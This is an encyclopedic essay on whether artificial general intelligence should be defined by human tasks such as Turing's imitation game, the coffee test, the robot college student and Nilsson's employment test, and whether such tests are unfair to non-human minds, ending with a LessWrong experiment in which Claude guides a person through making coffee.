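# Defining artificial general intelligence by human tasks, and whether such tests are unfair to non-human minds

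## Tests that define AGI by what people can do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of problems. People disagree about how wide the range must be and what to measure it against. Many of the best-known proposals use human abilities as the measure. Under these proposals, a system counts as AGI if it can hold a conversation, make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earn a university degree or do the jobs people are paid to do. Critics object that such tasks suit human bodies, senses and habits, so an equally capable mind of another kind could fail them.

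The word "general" distinguishes AGI from "narrow" AI, software that does one kind of thing. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that it could not apply its skill to anything else without substantial human reprogramming. Moving Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, to insurance or call-centre work would have meant rebuilding much of it, which the paper likens to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson,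 who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's research as frivolous.

These researchers wanted AGI to handle new problems as well as a broad range of tasks. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, which is also roughly true of individual people. He still did not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily be able to solve arbitrary new problems or transfer what it learned in one domain to another. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, likewise include in AGI the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

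Deciding whether an actual machine is AGI requires an operational definition, which states what test a system must pass. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper proposing levels of AGI, say such a definition is needed because of how people use the term. Laboratories name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict its arrival, and some researchers treat it as the point at which extreme risks begin. Two forecasters who give different dates may have different machines in mind. Lawmakers face the same problem, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions in use.

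### Four classic tests

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He chose typing to separate intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine would not be penalized for its looks or voice. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

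Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. He never made that figure a pass mark, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson stressed in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* after promoters announced that a chatbot had passed by fooling 33 per cent of the judges. Contest organisers have had to set their own thresholds. Muehlhauser expected the $100,000 Loebner Prize to require a program that could fool half the judges over thirty minutes and interpret sound and pictures.

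The coffee test began as a prediction that machines would fail. In July 2007, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* quoted an interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Wozniak said the robot would have to, among other things, find its way through a house, take a wrong turn, go back and recognise what might be a coffee machine. He thought a person spends ten or twenty years learning all this.

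J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test at a 2009 workshop on AGI, which he described in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Adams and colleagues, including Hall and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, published it as the "Wozniak Test". The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose occupant has no special knowledge of robotics. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but receives no physical help. Hall thought the test was hard to cheat because anyone who wanted only the coffee would find it much cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot than to hand-code the skills. The sensible way to pass was therefore to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. MIRI quotes a shorter version from Goertzel and colleagues, in which the robot must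 "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee".

In 2012, Goertzel proposed the robot college student test. He would accept that AGI had arrived when a robot could enrol at a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) called tests of this type relatively straightforward measures of full human-level AGI, but he thought partial progress was harder and more controversial to measure.

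Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". In a 2005 passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed that AI programs should have to do the work that people normally do, and he would measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He drew his examples from America's Job Bank, which Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, said listed more than 1,500 jobs. They include paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He replied to colleagues who might find this far too difficult that "humans do all of those things". Machines only had to be capable of automating a job, whether or not employers actually replaced anyone.

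Muehlhauser presented the tests in this order, from apparently easiest to hardest, and leaned towards Nilsson's. He suggested making it more precise with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. He admitted that this would be a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He defended it by supposing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each skill. An AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thought and no need for sleep could presumably train itself much sooner. This defence works only for a machine with those advantages, because one that learned as broadly as a person but no faster would fail, as every individual human would.

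### The parts of a human-task test

When people use the four proposals to define AGI, all four are human-task definitions with the same parts: a list of tasks, a body or channel through which the system does them, a human baseline, and a rule for combining the results. The human baseline is the people examiners compare the system with, and the conditions those people work under.

| Test | Tasks | Body or channel | Human baseline | Combining rule |
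|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Conversation on almost any subject | Typed text | A man playing the same part | How often interrogators choose wrongly |
| Coffee test | Finding, making and serving coffee in an unfamiliar home | A robot that moves, sees, handles objects and talks | A 10-year-old with some practice | Success at the whole chore |
| Robot college student | The courses of a degree | A robot attending as students do | Human students | The university's rules for graduating |
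| Employment test | Jobs from a long list | Whatever each job needs | People who do the job acceptably | The fraction of jobs done |

A designer can change one part of a test without changing the rest. Adams and colleagues describe a "virtual school student" that follows a real high-school class through a simplified virtual world. It gets the textbook in symbolic form and need not process video, recognise speech or keep its balance. The test still covers schoolwork, but systems without those abilities can now attempt it. Many later definitions dropped physical tasks altogether. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that this happened because machines kept struggling to handle objects, and that AGI came to mean first mastery of cognitive tasks and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

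Human baselines vary as widely. Hall guessed that a 10-year-old would need a week of practice in different homes before managing the coffee test almost anywhere. Morris and colleagues complain that many definitions leave open both "what tasks?" and "which people?". They compare a system on each task with adults who already have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate adults set the standard for written English. A newer DeepMind framework, described in Fortune (2026), uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The same essay could therefore rank above the median under one framework and below it under the other.

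The rule for combining results across jobs can by itself decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system does 1,400 of 1,500 jobs acceptably and cannot do the remaining 100, all of which need hands. Nilsson's measure would put its progress at 93 per cent. The system would pass a test that requires most jobs but fail one that requires all of them. OpenAI's charter uses "most", defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In discussing forecasts of "human-level" AI, AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine able to match people at everything might look very superhuman, because machines already far exceed people at some things.

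### What passing and failing prove

A test is sufficient for AGI if every system that passes it is generally intelligent, and necessary if every generally intelligent system passes it. A single false positive (a system that passes without being generally intelligent) shows that the test is not sufficient, and a single false negative (a generally intelligent system that fails) shows that it is not necessary. Anyone who defines AGI as passing a test is committed to the test being both sufficient and necessary.

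Most inventors of these tests did not offer them as full definitions of general intelligence. Turing saw that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and he asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. His reply treats passing the test as sufficient, and perhaps not necessary. Goertzel likewise says he will grant that a robot is an AGI once it has its degree, which implies nothing about a robot without one. Nilsson, quoted by Adams and colleagues, argued in the other direction, that real human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that most paid tasks could be automated. Hall called the coffee test a *pons asinorum*, the old name for a proposition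 in Euclid that weak students could not get past, and the published roadmap places it short of human-level AGI. The complaint that human tasks are unfair to other minds therefore applies most strongly to those who treat failure as proof that general intelligence is absent.

False positives are easier to find because some have already happened. "Eugene Goostman", the chatbot that Aaronson wrote about, is one if fooling a third of the judges counts as a pass. Another is Racter, a simple special-purpose program with a published book. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* uses that book to show how loosely worded "first AI to do X" milestones go wrong. A programmer could also pass a test made up of many tasks by writing one specialised program per task and a simple harness to choose between them, which Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement". Nilsson's measure has this weakness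 because it counts the jobs that machines can do, so 1,500 separate machines would score full marks, though he argued for building general-purpose systems that could be taught any job. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. In the "Turing-AGI Test", which Andrew Ng proposed in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the judge may design any experience and does not reveal it in advance to the AI or to the human subject.

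Chess is the best-known case of a test that looked sufficient until a machine passed it. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that a machine might instead succeed by a method as effective as the wheel, and as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no sign of one. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a grandmaster-level program would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. By 2013, when MIRI recalled these predictions, computers had outplayed the best humans for about fifteen years and AGI still seemed decades away. Muehlhauser suspected that he would have made the same mistake about self-driving cars if he had worked in the 1960s, because he would not have foreseen that Google could map almost every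 road in advance.

Newell and Good were generalizing from people. A person who plays chess well can also learn a language or run a household, so chess skill in humans is a fair sign of many other abilities. Deep Blue played chess well but had none of the others. University and vocational exams can mislead in the same way when a machine takes them because, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes, their designers built them to distinguish between people. Mitchell similarly says that a machine's score on the bar exam or the SAT does not guarantee that it can go out and do what a person with a similar score could do.

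### Why measure against people at all

The case for a human yardstick is largely practical. People are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so a test that ordinary people pass is known to be passable by at least one kind of general intelligence. Muehlhauser's battery of exams lacks this assurance. Human tasks are also concrete. Anyone can tell whether there is coffee in the cup, and a registrar can tell whether a student has graduated, without a theory of how either was done. Not needing a theory mattered a good deal at the 2009 workshop, where, by Hall's account, the main difficulty was that nobody knew how intelligence works or which parts of it are essential.

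Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems require different abilities, and being good at one can mean being worse at another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, a test based on human tasks could still be worth running, but it would measure how close a machine comes to one particular set of abilities, which shouldn't be called "general."

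A test of human tasks could be worth running whatever the right theory of intelligence turns out to be, because its results matter to people. Morris and colleagues want tests built from real tasks that people value, including socially and artistically, even where these are harder to score than a standard benchmark. A machine that could do most paid work would transform the economy whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. A false negative matters little to an economist, since a brilliant mind that can do none of the work people want done will not displace any workers. It matters more to someone using AGI as a marker for danger, because a system might outwit people in important ways and still fail at an everyday task such as finding the coffee in a kitchen.

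## The argument that alien minds would fail these tests

A generally intelligent system that fails a test because it has no hands, or because it has never seen a kitchen, is a false negative. Critics of human-task definitions argue that all the classic tests allow such cases. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A mind could be as capable as a human one and still have a different body, different senses and a different culture.
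2. The tests require a body, senses or cultural knowledge like ours as well as intelligence.
3. So a mind as capable as ours could fail them.
4. So failing them does not show that a mind lacks general intelligence.

The alien in this argument stands in for any machine with the same abilities and handicaps, since an alien is not artificial and so could not itself be AGI. A definition has to fit every possible AGI, so a counterexample can be imaginary. There are also real counterexamples. Late in his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have carried a cup across a kitchen, and nobody took this as evidence about his intelligence.

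Calling a mind "as capable as ours" in the first premise requires a way to compare the two without relying on the disputed tests. Someone who thinks human tasks are the only measure of capability will deny that there is one. The argument is therefore most persuasive when the alien has done something that almost everyone would accept as proof of ability.

### An alien takes the exams

A hypothetical engineer lives in a sea of liquid methane at about −170 °C. It has no hands. It speaks by radio and uses radio to direct the machines of a large chemical industry. It also proves theorems, some of which human mathematicians have checked and found to be new.

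The alien engineer could not take the coffee test in person, because the methane in its body would boil at room temperature. The task would also be unfamiliar, since water is a kind of rock where the engineer comes from, and making coffee would mean melting a mineral and soaking roasted seeds in it. The engineer could instead send a machine to the house and steer it by radio, and after some months of practice it might make a decent cup. The examiners would then have to decide whether a remotely steered machine counts as the candidate, but their decision would not change how intelligent the engineer is.

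Turing's imitation game is easier for the engineer, because the players only exchange text and the engineer can learn English over the radio. But the engineer has to pass for a person. The first question in Turing's own example is about the length of the player's hair, and an alien that answered honestly would lose immediately. With enough reading, the engineer might learn to lie convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists other ways an intelligent creature could fail. It might refuse to play games of pretence, or the unspoken conventions of its own language might be so different from ours that its replies seem bizarre.

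An alien engineer that lives in liquid methane would do well in a mathematics degree by correspondence. But Goertzel's test requires the candidate to attend classes as human students do, and keeping a tank of liquid methane in a lecture hall for three years would be expensive. Of the jobs on Nilsson's list, the engineer might manage geographer or paralegal after training. It would need machines to wash dishes or help a roofer, and a very long education in human relationships to counsel married couples. Its own job, managing a methane refinery, would not count because America's Job Bank did not advertise such jobs. The engineer would score low on Nilsson's measure at first, and higher as it learned.

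The engineer fails some tasks because it knows nothing about kitchens, English or marriage, which it could study, and others because it would boil, which study would not prevent. A defender of the tests can reply that a mind as capable as ours will eventually pass, because it will learn what it does not know and build what it lacks. The defender may be right, but this could take years, and examiners who see only the first attempt will draw the wrong conclusion about the mind's ability. The third step of the argument is strongest when the candidate takes the test in its own body and without time to prepare.

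### Humans take the alien's exam

Suppose the engineer's colleagues want to know whether humans are generally intelligent. They ask a human to enter a stranger's refinery, find a leaking valve by its radio noise and seal it. They test whether the human can pass for one of them in a conversation held in radio pulses. They offer the human a place at their university, which is at the bottom of the sea, and count how many of the jobs in their economy a human can do. The first human they test freezes to death before starting, and they conclude that humans are narrow systems that work fairly well within a small range of temperatures.

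People would object that they needed heated suits, translators, radio equipment and a few years to settle in. The engineer wanted the same accommodations in the kitchen. Anyone who thinks the refinery exam proves nothing about humans needs a reason to think the kitchen exam proves something about aliens.

Humans would fail some tests even with help. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists things that software can do and unaided people cannot, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. It also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a fixed but random order. All the information still reaches the brain, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well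 as other people. The human visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture, and a mind that did not rely on this would find the exercise easy.

Yampolskiy infers that humans are not general intelligences. By his definition, an AGI can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so AGI differs from human-level AI. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy's standard does not favour humans, but no person meets it, and perhaps nothing else does either. The more common response to the reversed exam is that humans are general enough and the aliens chose a bad test.

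### Seagulls, dolphins and packs

The best-known version of the argument, from French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), is set on a Nordic island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, staying aloft would include clouds, and having wings and feathers would include penguins. They give up on a definition and devise a Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens and may run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

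The philosophers' test for flight rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. It is a test for flight as practised by a Nordic seagull. French concluded that Turing's game is likewise a test for intelligence as practised by a human being.

The story appeals partly because we already know helicopters fly. We have a theory of flight that does not mention seagulls, but no equally settled theory of intelligence. French saw this and suggested that philosophers of AI might need a theory more than a test. He expected it to cover abilities such as forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment. Without such a theory, anyone who loosens the Seagull Test so that helicopters pass has trouble saying what else should pass. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs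 already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that AI's admirers were comparing the path of a projectile from a huge cannon with a bird's and announcing that they had achieved flight.

French also argued that a being's body would affect its answers in Turing's game even though the players communicate only by typed text. He described a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have a very different experience of riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers or walking down a crowded hallway, so its concepts would call up different associations. An interrogator could detect these differences with what French called subcognitive questions, which probe the unconscious links between concepts. She first polls a sample of people, asking them to rate, for example, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves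 as a hiding place. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the poll. French thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could match people's answers, and that every sufficiently broad set of questions would include some subcognitive ones.

If French was right, the second premise holds even for the test that Turing designed to leave bodies out. But his prediction about machines has not lasted well. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney 2001) showed how a disembodied computer could answer such questions using statistics drawn from text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that people agree as much as French supposed, noting that at least one of its writers thought "Flugly" a terrible name for a bear. It also sees no reason why a learning machine could not pick up the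 associations as children do. French (2000) still held that the test was "too hard and too anthropocentric" for anything but a carbon copy of ourselves. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. According to the university's Erika Johnson, they identified actual humans as human much less often.

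An interrogator with French's polling data would be harder to fool. Still, GPT-4.5 learned to talk as if it had a body because it learned from people's writing. In this respect it is much less alien than the methane engineer. The argument about false negatives has little force for language models in a typed conversation, though it still applies when a task requires hands.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply the argument to tests of AI in general. They ask why apes are not the standard for general intelligence, since apes presumably have it despite being bad at spelling. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. If we leave a language model's server in the desert with no power source, or enter a self-driving car in a chess tournament,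 and conclude that these systems lack general intelligence, "we risk being as unfair to them as a dolphin would be" if it blamed us for performing poorly in its environment.

Asking whether an accommodation would cure a failure is a good way to separate handicap from inability, and it distinguishes the server from the car. The server regains its abilities when it is plugged in. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the car would still not play chess if the organisers put the board in front of its cameras, and they accept that such machines are much narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument about isolated blunders is stronger. An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made a mistake no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

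*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems out of 100 using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The researchers switch off some external tools during testing so that a strength in one area cannot disguise a weakness in another. One critic objected that this assumes a mind is a single self-contained piece, and imagined an AI built like the "tines" in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them, exchanging thoughts by high-pitched sound, make up one person who can hold a conversation. The AI's parts would likewise be stupid alone and intelligent together. Examiners who mistook some of those parts for external tools and switched them off would not be testing the whole mind.

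The examiners could avoid the mistake by testing the whole pack, so the example does not refute the definition. It does add to the first premise, which covers differences of body, senses and culture but not the number of bodies that make up a mind. Examiners have to decide what counts as part of the candidate before they can test it. Another commenter on Leiter Reports raised the same problem for language models, asking whether the candidate is one conversation, one version of the model, or all of the model's activity at once.

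### The alien on the radio

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, used the example of an alien to argue that AGI had already arrived. They started from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can handle "almost all" of the cognitive tasks that people can. They set aside demands that nobody makes of individual people, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. The four researchers held that the best language models had met the first two.

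They considered the objection that language models have no bodies. Their answer, reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, was that people would call "a disembodied alien communicating by radio" intelligent, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They added that Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They concluded that demanding a body only of AI was an "anthropocentric bias".

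At most, this shows that lacking a body does not rule out general intelligence. A pocket calculator has no body either, and the authors agree that it lacks general intelligence, so their positive case must rest on the conversations and the medals. The readers who replied at Daily Nous objected to the alien example itself.

Daniel Story pointed out that the authors had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve moving and handling things. A disembodied alien might be intelligent, he wrote, but it would not have general intelligence as they defined it. The authors have two possible answers. Their definition includes the words "almost all", which leaves room for exceptions. And in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, they deny that they are stipulating a definition and say they work out the shape of the concept from cases, "from Einstein to aliens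 to oracles". The second answer means they are not bound by the definition's exact wording, but their verdict then depends on intuitions about the cases. They would also have to show that movement is separable from intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute that, since they count grasping with five fingers and seeing objects in a cluttered room among the things that require intelligence.

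Will Conner objected that the paper sets out to show that language models are *generally* intelligent, but its examples of an alien and a brain in a vat show only that we would call such things *intelligent*. He thought it plausible that general intelligence also requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. On that view, a body matters because it lets a mind act and learn from the results, but it need not be a human body. He noted that many people are happy to call molluscs intelligent. He added that Hawking was unlike a brain in a vat because he was an embodied person who acted on his own initiative with technical help.

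This is a good objection to the alien on the radio, about which we know only that it answers questions. It doesn't apply to the methane engineer, which lacks hands but sets itself goals, acts through its machines and finds out whether the refinery works. A defender of language models would do better to compare them with the engineer, and would then have to show that they do similar things. The paper declines to make that comparison. It replies that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that answers accurately only when asked, would count as intelligent without any goals of its own, a claim for which Conner wanted an argument.

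The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the definition would also include systems that aren't intelligent. A large enough look-up table, which stores a reply for every possible input, could handle any task done through a keyboard, and "no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent." A test can easily produce both false positives like this one and false negatives like the methane engineer.

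Nobody could build the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that a table for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Maudlin accepts this but says it is irrelevant, because his claim is about what intelligence is. He is right that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but they could still be strong evidence of it, because the universe is too small to hold such a table.

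Maudlin's more important claim is that a system's origin is part of the evidence for whether it is intelligent. A shopper can tell by looking that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but should stop trusting its appearance on learning that many people are making imitation fruit. He argues that we can likewise reasonably infer intelligence from a person's behaviour and refuse to infer it from the same behaviour in a computer built by engineers. He would trust that behaviour more in a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved somewhat as we did. If he is right, the example of the alien on the radio doesn't support the claim that the language model is intelligent, because we have a reason to believe the alien is intelligent that we lack for the model.

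Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, defended a similar asymmetry about consciousness. They argue that if sophisticated creatures have evolved on many planets, humans would be strangely lucky to be among the few that are conscious, so we should assume by default that the others are too. A robot designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness does not warrant the same assumption. This reasoning applies only partly to intelligence. A machine can produce a friendly greeting without feeling friendly, but it is much harder to see how one could repeatedly produce correct proofs of new theorems by imitating only what proofs look like.

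Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, a complete explanation of the brain would remove any need to suppose that humans are intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, stress that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same classification, but when there was little evidence, the people tended to withhold judgment and the models answered with confidence. Such overconfidence is a defect in a judge of news, but a difference in process is not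 a defect by itself, and the methane engineer's thoughts presumably run on processes nothing like ours. Maudlin asks that a mind do things in "appropriately similar ways" to us. Unless someone can say which similarities matter without simply using humans as the standard, the word "appropriately" may reintroduce the bias he disclaims.

### AGI as a name for human-like ability

A defender of human-task definitions can accept this whole argument and still keep the definition, because "AGI" may just be a name for AI that can do roughly what people can do. In that case, excluding a machine like the methane engineer is no more a judgment of its intelligence than excluding a California sparkling wine from the name "champagne" is a judgment of its quality.

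Nobody can refute a stipulation, but this one fits poorly with the word "general". Goertzel, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, called AGI an abstract notion "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings", and thought researchers focus on the human level because it is a more concrete target. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and they accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing its meaning in order to declare success.

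If AGI means human-like AI, machines could still have broad and dangerous abilities of another kind before AGI exists. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks "strict AGI". She warns that people who expect to see it before superintelligence could be unprepared, because a machine might far surpass us in many respects without resembling us.

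Usage will not decide which meaning is correct. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* commentary, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing himself called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. A commenter on Leiter Reports imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. They do it for fun, but it involves no strategy or choices, so it is unclear whether it counts as a game. The word "game" works well enough until such a case arises, and the commenter thought it would then be better to invent new categories than to argue over the old one. A modest version of this advice for AGI is that people who mean human-level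 or human-like AI can say so, and the objection about alien minds would then no longer apply.

### Tests that only certify success

The other strong defence is that a test can be useful without being a definition. French's two philosophers assure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing", so they offer no opinion on whether a rejected machine can fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for the same reason, the charge that Turing's test is chauvinistic has no force against someone who treats passing only as sufficient for intelligence. That person already accepts the fourth step of the argument and makes no false claim about an alien that fails.

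This neutrality is harder to keep once something depends on the result. Suppose the island licenses flying machines, and the only way to get a licence is to pass the Seagull Test. The inspectors can sincerely say they have no view about helicopters, but the helicopters will stay on the ground. Engineers who want a licence will spend their time on the seagull's characteristic dip, which has little to do with flying. The computer scientists Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes raised this kind of worry about AI, arguing that a test for it should not focus on one species' intelligence. French agreed that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he thought the test nearly useless because so few intelligent things could pass it.

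### What "unfair" can mean

A test can be unfair as a measurement or as a way of treating someone. It is unfair as a measurement if equally intelligent candidates get different scores because of something other than intelligence. This kind of unfairness misleads whoever uses the result, as kitchen scales would mislead a cook if they added 200 grams to anything in a red bowl. The four-step argument shows at most that the tests are unfair as measurements. The people harmed are those who trust the results, such as a regulator who becomes less concerned about a machine because it cannot make coffee.

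A test may need to treat candidates differently to be accurate. If Maudlin is right that a system's history is relevant evidence, ignoring it would make the verdict less accurate. Equal treatment is also hard to define. Chen and his co-authors want to demand no more of machines than of individual people. A commenter on Leiter Reports answered that a fair contest would give both sides the same energy and space, because a person with a language model's memory and computing power ought to do at least as well. The first proposal equalises demands and the second equalises resources, so they favour different candidates.

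A test does someone an injustice only if they lose something they were owed. A person in Hawking's position would have a grievance if an employer used the coffee test to judge their intelligence. So would the methane engineer, if people dismissed it as an animal and drained its sea. Whether a machine could have such a grievance depends on whether it has interests, which these tests don't measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see two possibilities. If intelligence itself gives a being a moral claim on us, then people who overlook an unfamiliar kind of intelligence may wrong the being that has it. But intelligence may matter morally only because, in the creatures we know, it usually comes with the capacity to feel. In that case a machine could be very intelligent and feel nothing, and we could not learn how to treat it from even a perfectly accurate test of its intelligence.

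## What the coffee, degree and job tests demand besides intelligence

When a robot fails to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, the cause may be its reasoning, its grip or its ignorance of kitchens, and the failure alone doesn't show which. An examiner can find out by helping with one demand at a time, for instance by having a person carry out the robot's instructions.

### Coffee, step by step

The table below breaks the coffee test into steps, using the version that starts at the front door. The last column lists what people learn by growing up around kitchens, which a clever adult who grew up elsewhere might not know.

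| Step | Thinking | Body | Upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the kitchen | Keeping track of which rooms are left to check | Walking and seeing | Where homes usually have their kitchens |
| Recognising the equipment | Working out what could boil water or hold coffee | Eyesight | What kettles, coffee machines and coffee jars look like |
| Working the controls | Guessing what a button does, and guessing again when nothing happens | Fingers that press and turn | The symbol for "power", the way a gas hob lights |
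| Grasping and pouring | Doing things in a workable order | Hands, control of grip, balance | How full to fill a cup |
| Serving | Finding out how the householder likes it | Speech and a steady walk | What people mean by "a coffee" |

The entries in the last column vary between countries as well as between species. Goertzel's short version of the coffee test specifies an American house, where the robot can reasonably look for a coffee machine. In a British house, it may do better to look for a kettle and instant coffee.

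### A language model with borrowed hands

In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a December 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, philh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model that he could use free on his phone. He stood inside the front door of his London flat and sent photographs to Claude, which had to guide him through making a cup of coffee. He would follow simple instructions, such as going through a door or pushing a button, and would ask for clarification of anything more advanced. He did the walking, gripping and pouring, but Claude still had to reason, know about kitchens, and see the flat through occasional still pictures.

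Claude first asked him which way the kitchen was, and he told it to work that out. It sent him to the living room, which it mistook for a bedroom, then to the bathroom, then to what it called another bedroom. Its next instruction made little sense to him, so he walked a few steps down the hall and took a picture, which he admitted was a bit of a cheat in Claude's favour. Claude found the kitchen from that picture.

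Once there, Claude mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle, a blue Thermos mug for a French press and a jar of cocoa powder for instant coffee. When philh photographed the cocoa up close, Claude saw the mistake and picked out the right jar. When he held up the saucepan and asked whether it was the kettle, Claude correctly said that it was a saucepan and sent him back to look again. It then mistook the glare of the sun for steam, decided that he might not own a kettle, and told him to boil the water in the pan. His kettle was on a counter that none of his photographs showed, and Claude never asked for a view of the whole room.

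The stove was harder still. Claude told philh to push the knob in and turn it, and when he reported gas but no flame, it told him to shut the gas off at once. It concluded that the stove needed a lighter, although there was an ignition button. It also misidentified the pan's burner as the back right one, when it was the front right. He lit the back burner as instructed and sent a photograph, and Claude said the water was heating up. When Claude didn't correct the mistake, he moved the pan himself. He added milk and sugar without Claude's help, and the result was "a perfectly okay mug of coffee".

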